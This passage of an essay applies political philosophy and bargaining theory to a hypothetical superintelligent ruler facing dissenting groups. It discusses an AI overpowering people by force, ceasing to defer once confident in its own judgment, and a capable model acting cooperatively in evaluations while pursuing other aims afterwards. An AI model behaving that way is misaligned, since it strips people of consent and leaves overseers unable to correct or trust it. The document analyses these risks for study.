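Kant thought that people who cannot avoid living side by side may force one another to enter a common legal order, because otherwise nobody's rights are secure. This argument supports coercing a household that rejects every court, but it gives little support for coercing the region, which wants its own laws and courts and would only need to accept some shared way of settling disputes with its neighbours.

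Kant also considered a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a plank. Punishment could not deter him, since a possible execution is less frightening than certain drowning. Kant still thought the act was wrong, because the other man had not attacked him. If the movement's engineers are as innocent as the man who was pushed, the system may not kill them out of fear. But they may be less innocent than he was. By building something that could overpower everyone, they would expose the other 9.7 million people to a risk, and perhaps to a new ruler, that those people had never accepted, which is what the movement accuses the system of doing to its own members.

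### A weapon anyone could build

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more alarming reason for force. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

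An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Threats of punishment would then fail, because a few people would destroy a city even if it killed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this. Changing people's attitudes would not help much, since he estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The police would have to prevent every attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

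If one person in a million were willing to use such a weapon, the 10 million would include about ten such people. About eight of them would support the system, and the movement, with 300,000 members, would probably contain none. This argument therefore supports controls on everyone and gives no reason to single out people who reject the system.

The better reason to worry about the movement is that the rival system it is building could be dangerous. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The movement's engineers could make an equally serious mistake in good faith. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, add that a superintelligence might discover a "doomsday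 device" that is cheap and easy to build, and that having one actor strong enough to stabilise the world could help. If the rival had even a 1 per cent chance of killing all 10 million people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives. The movement's wish to build it seems unlikely to outweigh that.

But the governing system is also a superintelligence, and it could discover the same device or be wrong about its own safety. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of the powers he describes. The power to stop every attack could also be used to stop every protest, and a tyranny nobody could ever overthrow might be as bad as the disaster it prevented. Kant thought nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. By that standard, a ban on untested superintelligence has to cover the system's own upgrades and successors. If the system refuses inspection,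 the movement can claim with some justice to be building a defence. The movement also lacks the leverage that the great powers in AI 2040 have over each other, since they can threaten each other's data centres.

### How many people should have to agree?

Besides preventing disasters, governments build roads and set taxes, and somebody always objects. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they compare two burdens on each member. Others will often overrule her if a decision needs few people's agreement, but the group will spend a great deal of time haggling if it needs nearly everyone's. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two burdens.

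Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without numbers, but some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Let *k* be the share of people whose agreement is required, 100(1 − *k*)² the cost of being overruled, and 50*k*² the cost of reaching agreement. The total is:

100(1 − *k*)² + 50*k*²

The slope of the total is −200(1 − *k*) + 100*k*, which is zero when *k* = 2/3, so the best rule is a two-thirds majority. If machine negotiators cut the cost of agreement to 5*k*² by talking to everyone at once and drafting thousands of compromises, the total would be lowest at *k* = 100/105, or about 95 per cent.

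| Share who must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of agreement, people negotiating | Total | Cost of agreement, machines negotiating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 67% | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 2.2 | 13.3 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Requiring unanimity costs 50 per cent more than the best rule when people negotiate, but only 5 per cent more when machines do. The 8 million supporters would satisfy a two-thirds rule but not a 95 per cent rule, so a system that can negotiate cheaply has much less justification than a parliament for overruling the region. Even the 95 per cent rule would not protect the farmers, who make up only 2 per cent of the population.

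Greater harm from being overruled has the same effect as easier negotiation. If that harm were ten times as large and people did the negotiating, the best rule would again require about 95 per cent agreement. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights or property. They saw nothing special about a simple majority.

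The model leaves out several things that matter here. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the rules before they know which side they will be on, and they say their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions in which one side has a clear advantage. The farmers already know that they would lose every vote on AI in schools. The model also assigns a single cost to being overruled, though losing those schools might be a disaster for the farmers and make no difference to anyone else. It favors the existing situation, since slave owners could have blocked abolition under a unanimity rule. And it describes a group that governs itself, whereas a singleton needs nobody's vote. Buchanan and Tullock concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the cost of deciding matters.

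In the same chapter, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that communities whose members disagree about basic values should decide fewer things together, because agreement is hard to reach and people have good reason to fear being overruled. For the 10 million, that would mean a short list of common rules, with each group deciding the rest for itself.

### Holdouts

A rule that requires nearly everyone to agree encourages holdouts, who block an agreement to get better terms. Suppose a flood barrier worth $100 million needs land from 50 owners, and 49 have sold. The last owner might ask $90 million for a field worth $100,000. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of some American towns where a change in the permitted use of a piece of land went ahead unless 20 per cent of nearby owners objected. One stubborn neighbour could therefore gain little by refusing.

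Buchanan and Tullock thought that bargaining costs in a large group might approach infinity as the voting rule approached unanimity. If so, the formulas above understate how steeply these costs rise near unanimity, and the best voting threshold would be somewhat lower than they suggest. Machine negotiators could make bargaining easier, but they would not remove the owner's reason to hold out, and a good one working for the owner might get him an even higher price.

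Force is easier to justify against a holdout, who refuses in order to get a better price, than against most other people who refuse. Governments often take land for public works and pay the market price, which leaves the owner roughly as well off as before. The farmers are not holdouts, because no payment would make AI schools acceptable to them. But a ruler will be tempted to treat every objector as a holdout. Offering more money is one way to tell the two apart, but it is imperfect because a sincere objector may be poor enough to accept.

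### Children and people who want to leave

The case for leaving a group alone assumes that its members want to live as it does. In *On Liberty*, Mill complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him. He wanted the state to require a good education for every child but generally not to provide it. Children would take a public examination every year, and a parent whose child could not read might have to pay a fine. On religion and politics, examiners would ask only what various people believed and why. Mill feared that a general system of state schools would make everyone alike, and a superintelligent teacher would presumably have this effect more strongly than any ministry.

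The farmers could keep their schools under this arrangement, as long as the pupils learned enough to live elsewhere and human examiners marked their exams. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court gave parents more freedom than this when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, though Wisconsin law required attendance until 16. Justice William Douglas objected that the courts should have heard from all the children, only one of whom had testified. His objection seems right for the farmers' children too, at least once they are teenagers.

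Medical treatment for children is a harder case. Courts in many countries will order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds, though they would let an adult refuse one. Suppose human doctors cure 60 per cent of children with a certain cancer and the system cures 95 per cent. If 100 of the farmers' children had the disease, 35 more would die without the system's treatment. That seems enough to justify overriding their parents. If the figures were 94 and 95 per cent, the parents should probably decide. But the gap would widen as the system improved, and the farmers could lose control of more of their children's medical care every year even if they changed nothing.

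Adults who want to leave also need protection. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because the person signing it would be using their freedom to give up all their later freedom. Similarly, no promise to the farming community should bind a member for life. The community may refuse to speak to people who leave, painful as that is, but it may not lock them in or keep their identity papers.

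Shared property can also make it hard to leave a group. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled by a Hutterite colony, a religious farming community that holds its property in common, had no claim to a share of it. A 50-year-old farmer who would leave with nothing is not very free to go. The group could pay a modest sum to members who leave, or the system could pay it to avoid breaking up the farm.

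The region has its own minorities. If a fifth of its people preferred the system's courts, that would be 300,000 people, as many as are in the movement. Respecting the region's wishes could leave them under a government they had rejected, so they need basic rights that the regional courts cannot take away.

### What a common minimum might contain

These arguments support a common minimum that binds even groups with an agreement of their own. It might look like this:

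| Rule | Why it applies to everyone | Effect on the test case |
|---|---|---|
| No killing, assault or enslavement | Nobody is free or safe without it | Little, since no group is asking for this |
| No weapons of mass killing, and no superintelligence without outside safety tests | Punishment comes too late if one failure can kill everyone | Restricts the movement and the system's own successors |
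| No serious harm to outsiders, such as epidemics or poisoned rivers | The victims had no say in the decision | Farmers accept quarantine, and the region limits pollution |
| Basic education and urgent medical care for children | Children did not choose their group | Farmers' pupils sit examinations |
| Freedom to leave | A group's claim over adults depends on their choosing to stay | No group may hold its members |
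| A neutral court for disputes between groups | Nobody should judge their own case | The region keeps its courts for internal matters |

The list does not require anyone to use the system's services, live healthily, or stop campaigning against the system, and it leaves out most taxes. The groups can pay for a share in the flood barrier if they want one, but the barrier does not justify governing their schools.

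A justified rule does not justify every way of enforcing it. In the movement's case, the system should start with registration and inspection, confiscate computers if the movement hides them, and use deadly force only to stop something that is about to kill people. A police officer may have to shoot a suspect because she cannot stop him any other way, but a superintelligence could not justify killing on that ground if it could disable the movement's computers instead.

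### Who decides what counts as harm?

The main objection to a common minimum is that whoever defines harm can widen the definition without limit. Mill saw this danger in all preventive policing, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier. A superintelligence could find many more such connections than a police force could. It might show that the farmers catch more influenza without AI doctors and pass it on, that delays in the region's courts held up a hospital and caused 40 deaths, and that newspaper articles criticising its drug rules led some readers to take dangerous pills. All of these claims could be true, and together they would bring medicine, courts and the press under the minimum.

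More knowledge would not settle the matter. Steingrüber and Baum divide the problem of choosing an AI's rules into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength, and combining them into a verdict. Reasonable people can disagree at each step. Even if the system could predict exactly how many people would catch influenza, that would not determine how much illness the farmers' way of life is worth.

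A fixed list of enforceable rules would help, especially if each group that a new rule would bind had to agree before it was added. However, a list can be interpreted broadly. The United States Constitution gives Congress a limited list of powers, including one over trade between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power applied to wheat that Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown beyond his quota, even if he fed it to his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would buy less wheat and affect the national price. A list can also omit dangers that arise later. One written in 1900 would not have mentioned nuclear weapons. New dangers might justify temporary rules that lapse after a few months unless the groups renew them.

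An outside court could decide whether the system had stretched the list. The system should not choose the judges or be their only source of expert advice. Filburn's case shows that courts may approve such stretching, and a court has no army against a singleton. It could still announce that the system had broken its own rules, which might matter to the 8 million people who support the system.

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use force. The system would have to show, with evidence people could check, that a specific act was likely to cause serious harm to others and that no gentler measure would prevent it. Under this rule, the claim about influenza might justify a quarantine during an outbreak but would not justify closing the farmers' clinics.

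This rule is hard to apply to the movement for two reasons. First, the evidence may be dangerous to make public. Bostrom points out that if nuclear bombs had been easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard could not have explained why research had to stop without revealing how to build one. Judges might have to hear such evidence in private. Second, if the rival is nearly finished, there may be no time for a hearing. The system could then seize the computers first and prove its case within, say, 90 days, or return them and pay compensation. But nobody could make a singleton return them, so this would protect the movement only if the system had its own reason to keep to the rule.

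## Why would a system that could win by force negotiate?

Governments often negotiate with groups they could probably defeat, because a war would be expensive and they might lose it. A superintelligent system might have little reason to worry about either. A region that wanted to keep its own courts could then have a strong moral case and still have nothing to bargain with. In the political scientist James Fearon's analysis of disputes, what each side can expect from a settlement depends on how expensive a fight would be and how uncertain its outcome is.

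### Fearon's bargaining range

War is wasteful, so two rivals who could foresee its result would do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. In his example, two people divide $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each of them, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The settlements that both prefer to fighting are called the bargaining range.

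Suppose the system and the region dispute 100 units of control over the region's courts, taxes and land. The system would win a fight with probability 0.95, and fighting would do damage worth 3 units to the system and 10 units to the region.

- Force is worth 0.95 × 100 − 3 = 92 to the system.
- Force is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 to the region.

These two values are the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if negotiation fails. Any split that leaves the system with between 92 and 100 units is better for both than fighting, so the region can get at most 8. In general, if the system wins with probability *p* and fighting costs it *c*, the most the region can get is:

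100(1 − *p*) + *c*

| System's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the system | Value of force to the system | Most the region can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 95% | 3 | 92 | 8 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

As the system's victory becomes certain and its expected losses from fighting fall to zero, the most the region can get by negotiating also falls to zero. This is the central difficulty for negotiated cooperation with a superintelligence. The region may not even get that maximum. If the system could make one final offer, it could offer nothing, and the region would still do better to accept than to fight and lose 5. A more even-handed method, such as John Nash's theory of bargaining, can only divide what lies inside the range.

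The farmers may be safer than the region because they ask for less. Fearon measures the cost of fighting relative to what the parties are fighting over. If closing the farmers' schools were worth only 2 units to the system and force cost 3, force would be worth 0.95 × 2 − 3 = −1.1, and the system would do better to leave them open. If the cost of force fell below 1.9 units, the system would gain by closing them. The movement is in the opposite position because its rival system threatens everything the ruler has, so almost any cost of force would be small by comparison.

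### Why rivals fight anyway

Fearon found two main reasons why rational rivals might miss a settlement that both prefer. One is that they know different things and have reasons to mislead each other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

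The region could overestimate its chances, as Russia did. If it thought it had a 30 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 30 − 10 = 20 units from a fight and would refuse the system's best offer of 8. The system could say how strong it was, but a weaker system would make the same claim. The stronger system might have to demonstrate its strength, for example by switching off the region's radar for an hour, which would look very much like a threat.

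The other reason is the commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the stronger party will later be free to break. Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, but he thought these were rarer than they look. Mafia families, for instance, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The movement and the system could in principle take turns ruling, but this would also depend on whichever ruled first keeping its promise to step down.

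### Creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment

Hume described something close to the last row of the table in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), but with people in the position a superintelligent ruler would hold. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that people should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures would keep their possessions only by people's permission. He held that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they would be useless to people who had nothing to fear from breaking them.

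Hume gave animals as a clear example. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position toward them as toward animals, and that this led Europeans to abandon justice and even humanity. His wording suggests that the Europeans were wrong, and a powerful ruler could likewise underestimate how much its subjects matter.

The philosopher Annette Baier thinks Hume was mainly concerned with the relations between men and women. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), she reads him as adding rough equality of power to two earlier conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. She points out that children have rights under rules that only adults agreed to. On her more charitable reading of Hume, rules that suit the strong may also protect the weak, but the weak cannot depend on it. The farmers would be in that position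 if the system left their schools alone only because closing them was too much trouble.

Rawls included a similar condition in his "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make human cooperation possible and necessary. Under these conditions, people share a territory, are similar enough in ability that nobody can dominate the rest, can all be attacked, and have neither too few resources nor more than they need. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether these conditions would hold in a society that included AI systems with a sense of justice and aims of their own. Even a system no more capable than a person might copy itself easily, last indefinitely, and live on electricity instead of food. It could cooperate with people on fair terms but might not need to, and here they recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city.

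They think justice would still apply. In their view, the principles that suit human conditions rest on deeper convictions about fairness, equality and freedom, and a society of people and AI systems would have to work out new principles from those convictions. That seems right as a moral claim. The circumstances of justice explain why self-interested parties would accept fair terms, but a ruler with no self-interested reason to accept them may still owe them to the region. Kant would have thought so, since he did not make rights depend on strength. But the region also needs the system to act on what it owes, so the system must have a motive for doing so that lasts even when it is the stronger party.

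### Knowledge that only willing people supply

The most the region could get from an agreement falls to zero only if the system could win just as much by force. Suppose 30 of the 100 units exist only while the region cooperates willingly. The system could then win at most 70 units by force, and using force would be worth 0.95 × 70 − 3 = 63.5 to it, so the region could get up to 36.5. Even if victory were certain and without losses, the region could still get up to 30. So it matters a great deal whether people have anything that a superintelligence wants and cannot seize.

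One possible reason is that the system needs to know how people will respond to it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise AI research for treating the world as a fixed source of feedback, when people and other machines react to what an AI does. In their example, rival booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and restaurants listed as full end up with empty tables. Nearly everyone is worse off, even though each system does its job. The harder a system exploits a pattern in people's past behaviour, the faster people change their behaviour and the pattern disappears.

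A superintelligence might simply predict how people would react. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- **Novelty.** Nobody has lived under such a system, so past data are a poor guide.
- **Reflexivity.** People who know that the system is predicting them may react to the prediction.
- **Complexity.** There are too many combinations of people, institutions and machines to model.

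They also argue that open procedures let people contribute private information and challenge mistakes. If the system judged the region's courts by how quickly they settled cases, judges might press frightened tenants to give up their claims. The figures would improve, and the tenants might reveal the reason only to a ruler they trusted.

This is a good argument against ruling from old data, but a weaker one against a ruler that keeps watching and correcting itself. Trivedi and colleagues themselves observe that AI systems can change within days, while organisations and laws take months or years, so the system might keep up easily. Predictions can also remain correct when people react to them. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, an election forecaster can allow for voters' reactions and still be right. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent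 of the vote with no forecast, and loses one point for every five in the published forecast. A forecast of 50 per cent lowers her vote by 10 points, to the 50 per cent predicted.

The argument also concerns a world of many adapting parties, including other AI systems. A singleton would face only people, and it could make them easier to predict by taking away their choices. Much of what the region's people know is also about the region itself, so their knowledge would be most useful to a ruler that already cared about their welfare.

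### Gains from trade

The system might also want what people produce. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the grim assumption that a superintelligence cares nothing for people and wants only their output, such as zinc. If it has rivals of equal strength, people can flee to one that takes less, so each has a reason to take less. A singleton has no rivals, but if it seizes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce much next year. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by seizing everything, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it could get every year from a moderate tax. If it values a unit next year at δ times a unit now, it will prefer the tax when:

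δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the system taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to meet this kind of condition. He warns that making AI systems care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed for safety, could make a powerful one more likely to plunder.

This gives people some protection but doesn't lead to negotiation, because a monopolist in his model never pays for what it can tax. He accepts that the same reasoning would apply to a slave owner, who keeps slaves healthy because sick ones produce less. A ruler might also bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share if people then produced enough extra to make this worthwhile, which would be a real concession, though one whose size the ruler chose.

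People do bargain in another version of his model, in which the system has only one chance to take anything. They produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and offer to produce more if the system pays in advance. The system accepts if it is patient enough. If trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 40, it must value a later unit at least 0.8 times as much as a present one. But this works only if the 10 million stay united while living in poverty and the system has no way to make them work.

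These reasons to negotiate hold only if people produce something that the system could not get with fewer resources without them. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people and save its own capacity for harder problems. But people also take up land and energy, and comparative advantage gives the system a reason to trade with landowners without giving it a reason to let them keep their land. If farmers produce a surplus of 5 units on their land and machines would produce 50, a selfish system would gain by removing the farmers.

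### A ruler that doubts its own values

A less selfish system might negotiate because it was unsure what was good for people. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a machine uncertain about what a person wants can do better by letting that person stop it, because the person's choice is evidence of what they want.

Suppose the system is considering whether to merge the region's courts with its own. It thinks the merger has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the system asks first, and the region blocks the merger only when it would do harm, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the region is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*. The system should therefore ask as long as the region is wrong less than 40 per cent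 of the time.

This reason to ask weakens as the system learns more. Once it is 99 per cent sure that the merger is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it should ask only if *e*, the region's error rate, is below 1 per cent. A system that thought it could work out people's wishes for itself, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, might stop asking. It would also treat the region's refusal as evidence about the merger, which other evidence could outweigh, rather than as a decision the region was entitled to make.

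Doubt about its own judgment might give the system a more lasting reason to leave the region alone. A region with its own courts would provide the outside comparison that Rost feared might disappear under a superintelligent ruler, and it might reveal mistakes the system had not suspected. But the system could preserve the region for comparison without negotiating with it, and the region's independence would last only as long as the comparison was useful.

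### A ruler that values consent

Designers could instead try to make the system care directly whether people agree to its rule. If the system counted forcing the region as a loss of 40 units, force would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 3 − 40 = 52, and the region could get up to 48 in a deal. Even if the system were certain to win and lost nothing else by fighting, the region could still get up to 40. Greater power would not weaken this motive, though it would probably reduce the system's need for people's knowledge or labour.

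It is hard to decide how much consent should count. If it is worth 40 units, the system will override the region for anything worth more. Giving consent unlimited value would let every holdout veto any action, so someone who wants to poison a river could refuse to be stopped. A sensible design would require agreement for everything except enforcing the common minimum, but this again raises the question of who interprets that minimum. The designers would also have to make the system value people's freedom to refuse, because a system designed only to get people to say yes could talk them into it.

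Nobody yet knows how to build this motive reliably. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that current language models are good at analysing moral questions but act too inconsistently to have a real sense of justice. They expect that if future systems ever acquire one, it will most likely be because designers deliberately built it in. The region's safety would then depend on the skill and intentions of designers its residents may never have met. The residents would also have to make their wishes known before the designers finished, since the region might have no leverage over the system afterwards.

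### Promises made before power is settled

The best time for the region to bargain is before a handover, while it could still win a fight, but that is also when the commitment problem is most severe. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings, which help in many other dealings, don't help here because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate.

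Growing power creates a similar problem even if neither side can gain by surprise. Suppose the dispute is now over 100 units every year, and the region has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight today. By next year the system will be strong enough to win 95 per cent of the time. Both sides value each year's units at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so permanent control of all 100 is worth 1,000 units today. The region loses 20 units by fighting.

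- If the region fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 20 = 580.
- If it waits until next year, a fight will be worth only 0.05 × 1,000 − 20 = 30, so the system will need to leave it only 3 units a year.
- If the system gives up all 100 units this year to keep the peace, peace is worth 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 127 to the region.

The region does better to fight now than to accept the system's offer of everything for one year. A permanent split of 60 units to the region and 40 to the system would be worth 600 and 400, more than either would get by fighting. But the system would have no selfish reason to keep to that split next year, and the region knows this, so a fight can start without either side being mistaken or malicious. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

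Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in several kinds of commitment problem. The arrival of a superintelligence could be the largest and fastest such shift in history. It would also make small concessions dangerous. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. The region might similarly have good reason to refuse to let the system run its power stations, however cheap the electricity, because whoever controlled them could dictate the next agreement.

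Fearon notes that the rising side can remedy this problem by giving up some of the sources of its future strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, to give them less reason to attack. Before a handover, a company or government could similarly limit the system's hardware, or leave the region with its own power stations, computers and doctors. These measures would protect the region better than a promise, as long as the system could not later get around them.

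Rival AI developers might also agree to protect dissenters while none of them knows who will win. Two companies with equal chances of controlling the first superintelligence might each prefer a guaranteed share of influence to an all-or-nothing gamble. Fearon shows that if both sides dislike risk, there are settlements they prefer to fighting even if the fighting itself destroys nothing. The companies could promise that the winner would respect the loser's interests, and the deal could cover the region's courts. But the region would have to persuade someone to bring up its courts in the negotiations, and the winner would still have to keep its promise.

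### Could the region check the promise?

A machine might be able to prove its intentions in a way that a human ruler cannot. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single game where each would gain by cheating. If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can exploit the other. The region is not a program, but its engineers would not need to take the system's word if they could read its code and see that it would keep the agreement.

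The engineers would have to understand the code they read. Thompson notes that designers cannot yet reliably tell when and why even rudimentary AI systems will pursue certain goals, and a superintelligence would be much harder to understand. Testing its behavior is a poor substitute because a capable model may act cooperatively during an evaluation and pursue other aims afterwards, as Trivedi and colleagues point out. The engineers would also need to know that the code they had inspected was the code actually running, that no other copy existed, and that the system would not build a successor without the promise. A second AI could help them if the system did not control it.

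Inspection would also be of little use if the system could change its mind the next day. Human rulers have made promises believable by giving real power to a parliament or a court, but under a singleton no outside body could resist the ruler, so the constraint would have to be part of the system itself. There is some reason to think such a constraint could last. A system that wants to keep its promise also has a reason to protect that wish, since it would probably break the promise without it. A human king may have the same wish, but he will die, and his heir may not share it.

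Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital information can be copied exactly, so an institution could keep many copies of its founding values and use them to correct any drift. It could protect an agreement with the region in the same way. A machine might therefore be able to make a more durable promise than any human government has made, if its designers could first give it the values they intended.

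### When a bad bargain lasts

If the system could never break an agreement, neither it nor the people living under it could escape a bad one. If the region settled for 8 units because it was weak, later generations would get 8 units too. Its negotiators might also have protected the wrong thing. An agreement that permanently safeguarded the region's courts would be worth little if the system later settled nearly every dispute before it reached a judge. Trivedi and colleagues warn more generally that a society can settle into a bad arrangement that is difficult or impossible to leave, and that people make the early choices leading to it when they know least about the consequences.

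Permanence may still be worth the risk if the alternative is a promise that probably won't last. Suppose a permanent agreement gives the region 30 units a year, and a flexible one gives it 50 but may collapse in any later year and leave it with nothing. If the region again values each year's units at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the permanent agreement is worth 300 units. The flexible one is worth about 179 if the yearly risk of collapse is 20 per cent, about 345 if the risk is 5 per cent, and the same as the permanent one if the risk is about 7 per cent. So the region should accept worse terms in exchange for permanence only if it seriously doubts the system's good faith.

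Expiry dates, a common safeguard against permanent mistakes, could make the region's position worse, because the region would have to bargain for its protections again when it may be much weaker. Jefferson wanted constitutions and laws to expire, which makes rulers ask for their powers again, but here the expiring terms would protect the weaker party. An agreement that gave the region 8 units might come up for renewal after the system had become strong enough to offer 0.2. It would be safer to allow changes whenever both sides agreed, but the system might be able to persuade the region to sign almost anything. A clause that allowed only the region to reopen the terms would be better for it, though the region would have to win that clause while it still had something to bargain with.

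## What could an agreement with dissenting groups contain?

The common minimum would still bind every group, so an agreement would set how much each group could decide for itself beyond that. An agreement between the system and the region would also have to specify who enforces it, how people who dislike it can leave, and what happens to the rivers, money and computing power that both sides need. Several writers have designed whole societies around such agreements. Real governments have also made them with minorities, some long enough ago that the results can be judged.

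### Societies made of many communities

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a "framework for utopia". He thought people differ too much for any one society to suit them all. Under his framework, anyone may found a community with almost any rules, because nobody has to join it. A community may ban books or make its members share their income equally, though Nozick thought a national government had no right to do either. A central authority stops communities from seizing one another's people and property, settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave.

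The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants even less central authority. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities. The islands are associations that set and enforce their own rules, and members who will not comply leave or face exclusion (Norton 2021, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*). Norton adds that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom. The farmers could use it to live by their consciences without approving of anyone else's choices.

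Scott Alexander imagined a stronger central government in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex written twelve years before he defended a handover to AI. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. The colonies contribute to a united government, whose army stops them from invading one another or harming one another's climate with carbon emissions. Each colony also decides how much contact it has with the rest, so nobody could broadcast AI lessons to the farmers against their wishes.

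In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler offers a reason to agree more than a plan for government. He argues that if AI increased the world's resources a thousandfold, nearly everyone could be much better off than today, and fighting over shares would make little sense. Economists call a change "Pareto-preferred" if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler expects many compatible policies to roughly meet that standard.

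Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann propose voluntary cooperation as the main rule for a world of people and AI systems. In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of their book, Duettmann (2024) argues that voluntary dealings should usually be Pareto-preferred, because people tend to agree only to things they expect to benefit from.

| Design | Who enforces it | How people leave | Shared resources |
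|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia (Nozick) | A central authority with few powers | The authority protects the right to leave | Owners decide, with no forced sharing between communities |
| Liberal archipelago (Kukathas) | Each association, over its own members | Members go, or the association excludes them | No higher authority divides them |
| Archipelago (Alexander) | A united government with a joint army | An embassy gives them a free ticket | The government stops harmful pollution and provides ships to empty land |
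| Goal alignment (Drexler) | Nobody in particular | No rule | Everyone gets a reasonable share of a vast increase |
| *Gaming the Future* | Many systems that watch one another | Anyone may decline to deal | People negotiate what counts as property |

### Who controls the enforcer?

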